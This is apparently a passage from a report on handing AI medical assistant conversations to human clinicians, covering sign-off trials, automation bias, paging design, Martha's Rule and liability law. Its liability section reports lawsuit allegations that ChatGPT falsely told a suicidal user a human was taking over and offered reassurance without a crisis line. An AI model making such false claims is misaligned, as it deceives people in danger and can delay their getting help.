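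Vedadi and colleagues tested the system on 60 scenarios. Patient actors played each one by text three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a physician in the first few years of practice, and once with either a nurse practitioner (a nurse trained to diagnose and prescribe) or a physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human clinicians had to withhold advice and write the note and message. Experienced primary care physicians then reviewed all the notes and messages without knowing who had produced them, and a separate panel of physicians rated the results.

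| Result | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Warning symptoms covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct, as judged by an AI rater | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewing physician accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Reviewing physician's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |

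The table is not a fair comparison of AI and clinicians, because doctors learn to link their questions to a diagnosis and share it, and these doctors had not been trained to hold back. Whether a sentence counts as advice is also debatable. The raters found no case in which g-AMIE had definitely given individual advice, but the borderline cases included a suggestion that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings.

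Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing g-AMIE's work than physicians in an earlier AMIE study spent on a full text consultation. This comparison between separate studies is indirect. The saving over a phone call could be smaller, because typing to a patient is slow.

### When physicians' edits don't help

The last row of the table is its strongest evidence against relying on sign-off as a check on accuracy. The reviewing physician's edits did not improve g-AMIE's diagnoses in 56 of 60 scenarios (93.3%). They made the diagnoses worse in 13 of those (21.7% of all scenarios) and left them about the same in the other 43.

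The independent raters judged only half of the final decisions appropriate. They thought the physician had not edited the message appropriately in 43.3% of cases, and that there was too little information to act on in 6.7%. But neither group of human clinicians led to appropriate decisions more than 40% of the time.

The reviewers did more than click "approve". They saw a clinically significant reason to edit g-AMIE's message in 45% of scenarios, and they often shortened its long notes. Some of those cuts probably lowered their scores. For example, reviewers often removed g-AMIE's explanation of why it preferred one diagnosis to another, which a busy doctor may find superfluous but a rater may find useful. Vedadi and colleagues also point out that the reviewers had no training in the task, and that reviewers and raters may have had different ideas of what the note was for.

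Arithmetic probably explains part of the result too. Suppose that the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and that the reviewer corrects a share *r* of its errors but spoils a share *s* of its correct answers. Review then raises accuracy only if

(1 − *a*)*r* > *as*

Suppose a hypothetical reviewer corrects 30% of an AI's errors and spoils 5% of its correct answers. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the reviewer corrects 6 cases in 100 and spoils 4, so accuracy rises to 82%. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the same reviewer corrects 1.5 cases in 100 and spoils nearly 5, so accuracy falls to about 92%, because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to spoil. This fits the g-AMIE trial, in which edits helped the two human groups more often than they helped the AI, which had made fewer mistakes. As models improve, reviewers will have to become more selective about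 what they change.

The formula could mislead because it counts all errors equally. A reviewer may save a life by catching one missed heart attack, yet still lower the accuracy score by making five diagnoses of a mild skin condition worse.

### What a signature adds

The most certain benefit of sign-off is accountability. Sign-off is a real handoff because a licensed physician has read the case and taken responsibility for the next decision. Patients know who made the decision, and regulators can question that physician. The consequences for a physician who approves bad advice depend on liability law.

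Reviewers also commonly escalated cases by adding urgent tests or a higher level of care, both for g-AMIE and for the human groups. One of g-AMIE's notes from the trial, for example, didn't mention that the patient might need admission to hospital. In another, g-AMIE overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Vedadi and colleagues found that reviewers consistently corrected invented or misremembered details like this one. But the reviewers complained that the screen made escalation difficult, because they could only send the message or request another consultation and couldn't ring the patient.

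Reviewers may also know what is practical locally. Their edits tended to improve g-AMIE's follow-up plans but made its choice of tests worse. AMIE's plans in the Boston clinic were also weaker than the physicians', mainly in practicality and cost. A model can recommend a scan without information about how far away the nearest scanner is or whether the patient has a car.

A physician who talks to the patient may add more than one who edits text. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) reports 120 simulated telehealth encounters, in which the participants tested included primary care physicians, a Google-style "AI co-clinician" and OpenAI's real-time voice model. The physicians matched or outperformed the AI co-clinician in every area. They scored 84% on their lists of possible diagnoses, compared with its 73%, and led most in empathy, checking that patients had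 understood, and taking a thorough medical history. AMIE's best results against physicians come from typed conversations, which suit a language model and deprive doctors of much of what they normally use. A suicidal patient may benefit more from talking to a clinician by phone than from any correction the clinician could make to the note.

It is doubtful that sign-off saves time in practice. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI drafts for 24 patients and changed only about 8% of the content. The reviews took as long as before because the physicians were responsible for every line and had to check it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts, edited nearly all of those they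 used, and did not consistently save time. A service that reports large time savings should check whether its physicians still read the transcript.

### Automation bias

Reviewers can also fail by changing too little. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation despite evidence against it, is a particular danger when a physician signs off on an AI's work, because the physician starts with an answer that is fluent, complete and usually correct.

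Training doesn't remove automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from Pakistan, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI diagnosed six invented patients. They could consult advice from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three patients. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group whose advice had no planted errors, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three patients they concerned, scores on those patients fell by about 28 points.

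Experience helps but doesn't remove the bias either. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an older experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the last 40 mammograms, far more often than a clinic would tolerate, so the drop in normal use would be much smaller.

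An AI's advice can also have a modest effect on clinicians' decisions. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a sample, then saw an AI's estimate. They switched to the AI's answer in only 67 of 560 assessments, but 38 of those switches replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, while 29 did the reverse. Time pressure didn't make harmful switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

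Citations may help a reviewer catch an AI's mistakes, because the reviewer can check the source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, with 46 physicians who worked in dermatology. Each physician answered questions alone, then saw an answer with sources from an AI system called CORA, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones.

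When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians who saw no support for CORA in the sources kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source supported CORA, they kept it in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged the support, so the study can't prove that the citations caused them to change their answers. Still, the results make it risky to assume that citations will make a reviewer more careful.

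Results were more encouraging in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), where nine primary care physicians revised their plans after reading AI recommendations. Their overall adherence to guidelines rose to 70%. They mostly added useful tests, treatments and referrals, and made very few harmful changes. One physician rejected a suggestion to start a thyroid hormone before a test had confirmed the diagnosis. These physicians used the AI to fill gaps in their own plans rather than to approve a finished one, which may matter because they had already thought about the patient.

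### Designs that keep the reviewer thinking

Making clinicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's probably helps, but the physicians in the CORA study did this and still gave up 15 of 23 correct answers when a source seemed to support the wrong one. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a trial from the same year by Everett and colleagues, which tested the AI as both a first and a second opinion. Both arrangements led to better diagnoses than conventional resources did, but the combination of physician and AI did not prove better than the AI alone.

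*AI Consilium* also cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not restore their accuracy. Showing physicians the AI's confidence may not help either, because in the Boston clinic AMIE's confidence rose as its conversations went on, whether or not it was heading for the right diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues conclude that giving physicians the model's reasoning is unlikely to improve their diagnoses.

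*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) suggests a better first step, finding out whether the clinician and the model make mistakes on the same cases. Suppose an AI gives wrong answers for 10 patients in 100 and its reviewer normally misses 20% of errors. If the two fail independently, two wrong answers reach patients. If the AI's errors are concentrated in cases that also fool the clinician, the reviewer might miss 80% of them, and eight reach patients. A hospital can learn little about which situation it is in from the average skill of the AI and the reviewer, so it has to audit real cases for errors that both made. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* also notes that "cognitive forcing", making clinicians stop and question their first impression, did not reduce errors in a trial with medical students.

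The evidence so far suggests asking reviewers narrower questions than "Is this note all right?", which encourages them to say yes. A physician is more likely to add something if asked whether the patient could need to go to hospital tonight, whether the plan is feasible locally, and which line of the transcript supports the main diagnosis. The reviewer should also be able to call the patient in one click. A service could test its reviewers by occasionally putting a note with a known error in the queue, as long as the system can't send it to anyone. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch would measure oversight far better than the share of notes they approve.

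Clinicians could spend more time on each case if they reviewed fewer. A service might send them every conversation with a danger sign immediately, have them review a random sample of the rest, and give them enough time to read each transcript. The sample could reveal dangerous conversations that the software had classed as routine.

### Sending only some cases to a clinician

Several systems already divide consultations between an AI and a clinician, though they hand over at different points. K Health, a virtual clinic, hands over after the interview. Vedadi and colleagues report that its chatbot questions the patient and proposes possible diagnoses and treatments. A licensed clinician then reviews the transcript and deals with the patient, and the company issues no prescription without a physician's explicit review. Every patient reaches a clinician, so the chatbot never has to decide who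 needs one.

Polaris, from the company Hippocratic AI, handles relatively low-risk conversations, such as checking that patients are taking their medication or following up after they leave hospital, and doesn't attempt diagnosis. While one language model talks to the patient, several others run in parallel, including one that monitors the conversation for safety concerns. The system can hand the patient to a nurse. A routine call can still become an emergency, for example if a patient just home from hospital mentions chest pain, so safety depends on how well the monitor detects the change and how quickly a nurse picks up.

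*ASHABot* (Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues, 2024) describes a WhatsApp chatbot for community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India, who have only a few weeks of initial training and often look after pregnant women and newborns. When a worker sends a question, the bot searches documents chosen by doctors. If it finds no answer, it tells the worker that it doesn't know and forwards the question to nurse-midwives, who supervise the workers. Once at least three midwives have replied, the software combines their answers into a consensus, using a majority vote if they disagree, and sends it to the worker. If doctors on the research team approve the new information, it is added to the bot's documents.

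This deferral rule is sensible in principle, and its first half worked. During a 107-day deployment with 20 health workers and 15 midwives, the bot answered about 84% of 1,612 clinical questions itself. The workers called its answers helpful in nearly all their replies to a small poll.

Handing questions to the midwives mostly failed. The bot forwarded 264 questions, and the midwives reached a consensus on 19 of them, or 7%. Workers waited about 59 hours on average for a consensus, and by then most had found the answer elsewhere. The midwives ignored nearly four in five of the 6,915 prompts the bot sent them, and sent no answers after 5 p.m.

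The consensus rule made this worse, because the system needed three answers to each question and received an average of 2.3. Requiring three opinions is a reasonable precaution when the experts have limited training, but for an urgent question, one competent answer within the hour is more useful than three in two and a half days. The midwives were already overworked, were unpaid for answering, and worried about being held responsible for what they wrote.

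The rule has another weakness that better staffing wouldn't fix. The midwives saw only the questions the bot had failed to answer, so they never saw the ones it answered wrongly. In a pilot before the deployment, reviewers marked 9 of 374 responses as inaccurate, and under the forwarding rule all nine would have gone to a health worker without a midwife checking them. The research team did monitor answers during the study, but a permanent service would need to pay someone to keep doing so.

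ASHABot's connection rate, as the deferral rule uses the term, was about 7%, far below any break-even point in the invented examples. Its midwives were qualified and known to the workers, an advantage most chatbots can't offer. But each question went to a group, and no single midwife was responsible for answering it. A better version would assign each question to one midwife on duty and pass it to a second if the first hadn't replied within a set time.

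## Reaching an on-call clinician in time

Even when a rota names one clinician, that person may be asleep or busy with another patient, so a clinic's assistant needs a plan for every point where a page can go unanswered. Hospitals have worked on this problem for decades, though their patients already have nurses nearby.

### From trigger to record

A case passes through six steps from the assistant to a clinician and back. The time limits in the table are for an urgent case and are judgement calls.

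| Step | What should happen | How it can fail | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The patient's answers cross a threshold | The software misses the danger | The patient can ask for a person at any time |
| Message | A page reaches the clinician on duty | The rota is out of date or the phone is off | If the page isn't delivered within a minute, an operator rings the clinician |
| Acknowledgement | The clinician accepts the case | The clinician is asleep or ignores the page | After five minutes, the system pages a second clinician |
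| Decision | The clinician reads the case and decides what to do | Another emergency calls the clinician away | If there is no decision after ten more minutes, the case goes to the second clinician |
| Reply | The clinician phones the patient | The patient doesn't pick up | The clinician tries again, then a relative, then considers sending an ambulance |
| Record | The clinician notes the decision and who will follow it up | Nobody writes anything down | The case stays on the day staff's list until someone closes it |

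Acknowledgement is the easiest step to get wrong, because a delivery receipt proves only that a phone received the page and a read receipt proves only that someone opened it. The handoff happens when the clinician presses a button to accept responsibility for the patient. Until then, the assistant has to keep helping the patient and timing the clinician's response.

If each on-call clinician accepts a page within five minutes 80% of the time, adding a second clinician cuts the failure rate from 20% to 4%, provided their failures are independent. Often they aren't, because both clinicians depend on the same software. If the paging system is down 1% of the time, the failure rate can't fall below 1% however many clinicians are on the rota. The last fallback should therefore use a different channel, such as an operator with a printed list of phone numbers.

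While the patient waits, the assistant should tell them whom it has paged, when it will try someone else, and which symptoms mean they should call an ambulance immediately. It shouldn't promise that a doctor will call soon unless one has accepted the case, because a patient who believes help is coming may delay calling for help.

For problems that are urgent but not life-threatening, a public nurse or triage line can be the next fallback. NHS England (2026) reports that its 111 line took about 55,000 calls a day in June 2026, with an average wait of 81 seconds, and that 4.5% of callers gave up. But NHS England's final figures for that month show that only 45.5% of triaged callers spoke to a clinician or clinical adviser. A patient the assistant sends there may therefore get another software-guided assessment instead of the clinician they were waiting for.

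### What hospitals learned from emergency teams

Many hospitals have a medical emergency team, a group of clinicians who come to any ward when a patient is getting worse. They try to act before the patient's heart stops. The MERIT trial, published in 2005, tested these teams by randomly assigning 23 Australian hospitals either to introduce one or to continue with their existing cardiac arrest teams.

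*Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams* describes a study in which researchers collected data for two months, spent four months training staff in the hospitals that were getting a medical emergency team, then ran the teams for six months. The main outcome combined three events on general wards: cardiac arrests, unplanned admissions to intensive care, and unexpected deaths. The researchers didn't count arrests or deaths among patients with a do-not-resuscitate order.

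Staff called for help more often in the hospitals with new teams, making 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions compared with 3.1 in the others. But the main outcome was nearly the same, at 5.3 events per 1,000 admissions with the teams and 5.9 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The teams may still have helped. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* points out that the trial had few hospitals and that they varied a great deal, so it could have missed a real benefit. The choice of outcome may also have hidden a benefit, because a team that spots a failing patient early will often send them to intensive care, which counted as a bad event in MERIT.

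The other explanation is that staff still didn't call often enough. The surgery study was done in one hospital that spent 12 months preparing, three times as long as the MERIT hospitals. The hospital had 48.7 team calls per 1,000 patients, 5.6 times MERIT's rate, and long-term mortality was lower after the team began. But surgical patients may need more calls, and one hospital's results might not hold elsewhere.

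Later evidence is mostly favourable but observational. Tobin and Santamaria (2012), in *Medical emergency teams are associated with reduced mortality*, examined admissions across Melbourne's hospitals and linked medical emergency teams to fewer deaths after two years of service. The study adjusted for age, illness, type of admission and year, but hospitals that introduce a team often make other improvements at the same time.

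A clinic is unlikely to have a team on standby. *Impact of a Local Low-Cost Ward-Based Response System* cites research by Howell and colleagues in which the patient's usual clinicians responded instead, which was also associated with lower mortality. Those clinicians included trained physician assistants, so the approach involved more than paging existing staff.

MERIT suggests that the number of pages is a poor measure of success for a clinic adding an AI assistant, because pages can nearly triple without patients doing measurably better. The clinic also has to train the people who receive those pages, and four months may not be enough.

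### When the patient or family makes the call

Emergency teams usually depend on staff to notice that something is wrong. In 2021, 13-year-old Martha Mills died of sepsis in an English hospital after her family repeatedly raised concerns about her condition. Martha's Rule, which English hospitals began to introduce in 2024, gives patients, relatives and staff a number to call for an urgent review by a different team. Staff must also ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse.

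Use of Martha's Rule is growing quickly. People made 1,678 calls in July 2026, the most in any month so far, and more than 19,000 since September 2024, according to Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026). The most detailed figures come from NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026*, which covers the first 13,481 calls.

| Who called | Calls | Share about acute deterioration |
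|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 60% |
| Total | 13,481 | 32% |

About 19% of all calls led to a change in treatment or a transfer, for example to intensive care. The calls that weren't about deterioration included hundreds about delayed tests and medication problems, so not all of them were false alarms.

Nurses calculate early warning scores from measurements such as heart rate and temperature, and a high score triggers a review. Between June 2025 and March 2026, 2,255 of the deterioration calls concerned patients who already had a score. In 81% of those cases the score was too low to trigger a review, yet 69% of these low-scoring patients then had their treatment changed or were moved to more suitable care.

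NHS England concludes that the rule finds patients whom the scores would miss. That is probably true of some patients, but there is no comparison group. Ward staff might have noticed others an hour later, and a team that has just arrived at the bedside may be inclined to change something.

An AI assistant's trigger, like an early warning score, applies a threshold to limited information, so the patient should have a way to bypass it. A button marked "I'm getting worse and want a person" would reach the on-call clinician even if the software had classified the case as mild. The assistant could also ask the daily question of patients who have just gone home from hospital. In England, that question prompted 448 of the deterioration calls, and 80% of those led to a transfer or a change in treatment.

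People would also use the button for other complaints. In Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026), an anonymous nurse describes a hospital line that for years took five to ten calls a month, mostly from people worried that a relative was getting worse. Now that more people know about the rule, the line also gets complaints and questions about waiting times. The nurse wants clearer expectations and separate routes for those concerns, and a clinic could build both into its assistant.

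Call volumes look manageable so far. If all 221 hospital sites in the scheme took calls in July, each averaged about eight that month. A pilot in the emergency departments of seven NHS trusts produced 69 calls between September 2025 and March 2026 and needed no extra clinical staff, Healthcare Today reports. The NHS plans to extend the rule to all emergency departments by March 2028. Pressing a button in an app is much easier than finding a hospital phone number, so a clinic that offers one should expect more calls per patient than these hospitals receive.

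### What the page should contain

A clinician woken by the message "Patient unwell, please review" has almost no information to work from. Hospitals use two standard formats to prevent this. SBAR, which suits a short call or page, stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. I-PASS was designed for shift changes and has five parts: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness (including what to do if things go wrong) and synthesis by receiver, where the receiving clinician repeats back the main points.

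The best-known test of I-PASS, by Starmer and colleagues in 2014, compared error rates before and after trainee doctors in several children's hospitals began using it. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* reports that medical errors fell by 23% and preventable adverse events by 30%. The hospitals introduced the format together with training and other measures, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the format. Other changes in the hospitals over the same period could also have contributed.

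Newer replications mostly measure how staff use and rate the format. In *From Emails to EMR*, palliative care clinicians at a cancer centre switched from emailed handoffs to I-PASS. They rated the new handoffs as more accurate (4.2 out of 5, up from 3.5) and estimated that each patient took 1.7 minutes instead of 3. *Evaluating the Quality of Patient Handoff Communication in the Department of Medicine*, an audit at a Sudanese hospital, found that doctors stated how ill the patient was in 22% of handoffs before training and in more than two-thirds after the first round. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, also from Sudan, found improvement in every part of the format. These studies don't establish that such changes reduce errors, though it is reasonable to expect that they would.

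Software can fill in four of the five parts of I-PASS. The fifth requires the clinician to restate the case. This is a better acknowledgement than pressing "accept", which someone can do half asleep, because a reply such as "chest tightness, diabetic, I'm ringing her now" shows that the clinician has understood the page.

AI can draft the page, but the draft needs checking. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on 100 emergency visits. Only a third of its summaries were free of errors. 10% contained inaccurate statements, 42% contained invented details, and 47% left out something clinically relevant. Newer models probably do better, though g-AMIE's notes also had omissions.

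Omissions are harder to catch than misstatements. An on-call clinician can question a strange statement in a page, but can't tell from the page that it left out the patient's mention of fainting. A second AI may not help much, since *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes how models that grade clinical notes miss omissions. A fixed list of required fields is a simple safeguard. If the assistant never asked about fainting, the page should show "fainting: not asked" rather than nothing.

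Another safeguard is to label where each fact came from. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares computer records with a worker's own report and flags conflicts between them before writing the handover. In 13 cases from a simulated task, the system's handovers contained much less misinformation than those of a language model given both sources. The task wasn't medical, and nobody had to take over the work using the handovers. But the principle applies to paging a clinician at night, who would interpret "takes blood thinners" differently if the assistant had inferred it than if it came from last week's prescription.

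Mistakes in the record can also remain after the emergency. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) added AI-written notes with tentative, unsupported diagnoses to old hospital records, then had language models summarise them. The diagnoses passed into the summaries, and standard quality measures didn't detect the problem. If an assistant writes "possible panic attack" about a woman with chest pain, a later summary might describe her as having panic attacks, and the next clinician might take her chest pain less seriously. The experiment used synthetic notes and didn't include the most capable models.

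### How many pages one clinician can answer

A page takes longer to deal with than to read. The clinician has to open the record, phone the patient, decide and write a note. Suppose this takes ten minutes on average, and that pages arrive at random and go to one clinician in order. If *s* is the average time per page and *u* is the share of the clinician's time that pages take up, the standard queueing formula gives

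average wait = *s* × *u* / (1 − *u*)

| Pages per hour | Share of time taken up | Average wait before the clinician starts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 5 minutes |
| 3 | 50% | 10 minutes |
| 4 | 67% | 20 minutes |
| 5 | 83% | 50 minutes |

When an on-call clinician goes from two pages an hour to five, the wait for a response becomes ten times as long. At the higher rate, the clinician still has ten free minutes an hour on average, so the rota might look adequate to a manager who checks only the workload. Letting urgent pages jump the queue helps only if the software doesn't mark everything as urgent.

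People who get mostly false alarms also respond to them more slowly or stop responding, which hospital staff call alarm fatigue. A cautious assistant can cause this because emergencies are rare, so most of its pages will be false. As an invented example, suppose a selective trigger catches 90% of emergencies, and clinicians answer 95% of its pages in time because half are real. About 86% of emergencies then get a timely answer. If a more sensitive trigger catches 98% of emergencies, but only one page in twenty is real and clinicians answer 60% in time, that share falls to 59%. It therefore makes little sense to set the trigger without measuring how clinicians react to it.

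A clinic can reduce the on-call load without missing more emergencies by paging the clinician only about problems they could act on that night. A request for a repeat prescription can wait for the day staff. A nurse can ring patients whose answers are unclear and page the doctor only for those who need one. The clinic should also track the share of pages that lead to action, and review the trigger if that share falls. Under Martha's Rule, 60% of staff calls concerned real deterioration, a far higher share than most software is likely to achieve.

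### A worked case: chest pain at 2 a.m.

Consider a 58-year-old American woman with diabetes and high blood pressure. Her clinic has an assistant, one physician on call, a second as backup, and an answering service with a human operator. At 2:10 a.m. she writes that her chest has felt tight for half an hour. The clinic could specify the response as follows:

1. **2:10.** The assistant tells her to call 911 now and not to drive herself. It doesn't ask any questions first.
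2. **2:10.** At the same time, the system pages the on-call physician and alerts the operator. The ambulance doesn't depend on either of them.
3. **2:11.** The assistant asks whether she has called. It suggests that she unlock the door and find her list of medicines, and asks whether anyone is with her. It leaves advice on taking aspirin to the dispatcher or the physician.
4. **2:13.** If she hasn't confirmed that she called, the operator phones her and offers to stay on the line while she does. If she doesn't answer, the operator sends an ambulance to her home address, since she may have collapsed.
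5. **2:15.** If the physician hasn't accepted the case, the system pages the backup and the operator rings both. The assistant tells her that no doctor has answered yet and that she shouldn't wait for one.
6. **2:20.** If neither has accepted it, the operator rings the clinic's medical director. The assistant keeps talking to her until the crew arrives.
7. **After acceptance.** The physician phones her, then rings the hospital with her history. The assistant stops giving medical advice.
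8. **By 8:00.** A named member of the day staff finds out what happened to her, arranges follow-up and closes the case.

The patient should learn about the fourth step when she signs up, and the clinic should check her address then. The page itself could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Situation | Chest tightness for 30 minutes, still present at 2:10 (patient). Told to call 911; not yet confirmed |
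| Background | Age 58, type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure (record) |
| Assessment | Possible heart attack (assistant). Breathlessness, sweating and fainting: not asked |
| Recommendation | Phone her now. Confirm that an ambulance is coming |
| Reply needed | Your name and what you are about to do |

The patient may refuse to call 911, perhaps because she is worried about the bill. The physician should then phone her as soon as possible, since a doctor who knows her history may be able to persuade her. If she understands the danger and still refuses, the physician can look for another option she will accept, such as having a neighbour drive her to the hospital.

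The specification would be different if her pain had stopped before she wrote. The assistant could then ask about her symptoms and page the physician, who would have 15 minutes to call back. If nobody had accepted the case after ten minutes, the assistant would tell her to go to an emergency department. If the pain returned at any point, the assistant would tell her to call 911.

Many patients who follow these instructions will turn out not to be having a heart attack. Those false alarms are acceptable for a symptom this dangerous but would not be for a sore throat, so the clinic needs a separate specification for each kind of emergency. It should also test them with an unannounced page about a fictional patient, sent at 3 a.m. once a month, which would show how long the physician takes to accept a case and whether the backup's phone number still works.

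## Who is liable when a handoff is missing, late or wrong

If an on-call physician sleeps through a page about a woman with chest pain, or an assistant gives a man a phone number that nobody answers at 3 a.m., and the woman or man dies, the family may sue. Most of the American law that would decide the case comes from disputes about doctors, counsellors and passers-by. No court seems to have ruled yet on whether an AI company is liable for failing to hand someone over, so applying this law to assistants involves some guesswork.

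### The duty to help a stranger

In most of the United States, someone who sees a stranger drowning can legally walk away, even with a lifebelt within reach. Courts make people pay for harm they cause much more often than for harm they fail to prevent. However, Vermont and Minnesota require people at the scene of an emergency to give reasonable help, and France and Germany make it a crime not to.

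A bystander has no legal duty to help a person in crisis, but this rule does not protect someone who makes the danger worse. An AI company is more than a bystander because its software is part of the conversation. Most of the suits against OpenAI therefore allege that ChatGPT actively harmed people, for example by encouraging delusions, and treat the failure to refer them for help as one fault among several.

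A duty can also come from a special relationship, in which one party depends on or controls the other. Hospitals owe such a duty to their patients, schools to their pupils and jails to their prisoners. A clinic whose assistant talks to a registered patient almost certainly has one too. It is unsettled whether a company that offers a consumer app does. A plaintiff can argue that the company encouraged a lonely user to depend on its product. The company can reply that it never agreed to treat anyone and that it cannot confine users or take away their pills.

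The closest precedent favours AI companies, and they will probably cite it. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a young man who had died by suicide argued that the pastors who counselled him should have referred him to a psychiatrist. The California Supreme Court held that counsellors who were not therapists had no such duty, partly because imposing one might discourage people from offering counselling. However, a company that sells subscriptions and can add a referral to any conversation at almost no cost is very different from a church. *Nally* also offers less protection against a claim that the counsellor made things worse.

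### A rescue begun and done carelessly

Under section 323 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American case law that judges often follow, someone who chooses to help and starts to provide a service that another person needs for their safety must take reasonable care. They are liable for physical harm if their carelessness increases the risk of it, or if the other person is harmed by relying on them. Suppose a man at an accident tells the crowd that he has called an ambulance, then forgets to do it. He had no duty to call, but the others don't call because they believe he has.

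In *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, the parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died by suicide, claim that ChatGPT told him a human was taking over the conversation when it had not connected him to anyone, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). If that is true, the message may well have been more dangerous than saying nothing. To win on this theory, his parents would still have to show that the message increased the risk or that he relied on it.

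Another user, Michael Lines, survived a suicide attempt in March 2025 and is suing OpenAI for "negligent undertaking", the usual name for a claim under section 323. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that when he pleaded for help, ChatGPT replied that it wasn't going anywhere and gave him no crisis line. It also alleges that after he said he had taken enough pills to die, ChatGPT told him it was there to support him. A court may have to decide whether such assurances commit the company to anything. If "I'm here for you" counts as an undertaking, assistants make millions of undertakings a day. "I have alerted a counsellor" is much more likely to count, because it describes a specific step that the user might otherwise take himself.

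A cautious lawyer might conclude from section 323 that a company should not build a handoff at all, since a failed transfer could create liability where offering no transfer would not. This worry is partly right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten users in some group will die if an assistant only talks to them, and six if it can also transfer them to a counsellor. If courts hold the company liable for 10% of the deaths without the feature and 20% with it, the company should expect to pay for 1 death without the feature and 1.2 with it, even though the feature saves four people.

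But if courts also hold the company liable for 20% of the deaths that occur without the transfer, it should expect to pay for 2 deaths if it leaves the transfer out and 1 if it includes it, so adding the transfer becomes cheaper. The lawyer's advice is therefore sound only where leaving it out is legally safe. That is becoming less likely, because some states now require a crisis protocol and plaintiffs have begun to argue that a missing escalation feature is itself a defect.

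A company can also limit what it undertakes. "I'm trying to reach a counsellor, and nobody has answered yet" promises much less than "Help is on its way". OpenAI similarly tells users that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service. That warning should help protect OpenAI if the contact sleeps through an alert, but it might not if a reviewer leaves a flagged conversation unread all weekend, because OpenAI aims to review these within an hour.

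### A duty to warn someone else

In 1969, a student called Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They questioned Poddar and let him go, nobody warned Tarasoff, and two months later he killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, for example by warning them or telling the police.

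The psychologist had handed the case over, but the handoff failed. *Tarasoff* therefore suggests that passing on a warning isn't always enough if the recipient doesn't act on it. Other states have responded differently, and some permit therapists to warn but don't require it. California's legislature later narrowed the duty to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim.

The *Tarasoff* duty to warn mostly concerns danger to others. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeal court declined to extend it to a psychiatrist who had not warned the parents of a suicidal patient, although psychiatrists must still treat such patients with proper care. If a psychiatrist in California has no such duty to tell a patient's family, an AI company probably has none to text a suicidal user's brother.

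Threats against other people are a greater legal risk for the companies. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Another 30 suits against OpenAI, filed in September 2026, allege that ChatGPT induced a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in which eight people died (The Guardian, 2026). OpenAI has said that it banned the attacker's account months before the shooting but did not tell the police because it judged that the case fell below its threshold for reporting.

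Extending *Tarasoff* to AI companies has some appeal, because OpenAI already employs people who read flagged conversations and report some users to the police. But these reviewers see only text. A jury that knows how a case ended will find the warning signs obvious, and a company that fears such juries will report many more harmless people. A narrower duty might work if it covered only cases in which a reviewer had read the conversation and concluded that someone was in serious danger. However, a company could avoid that duty by hiring fewer reviewers.

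### A missing handoff as a product defect

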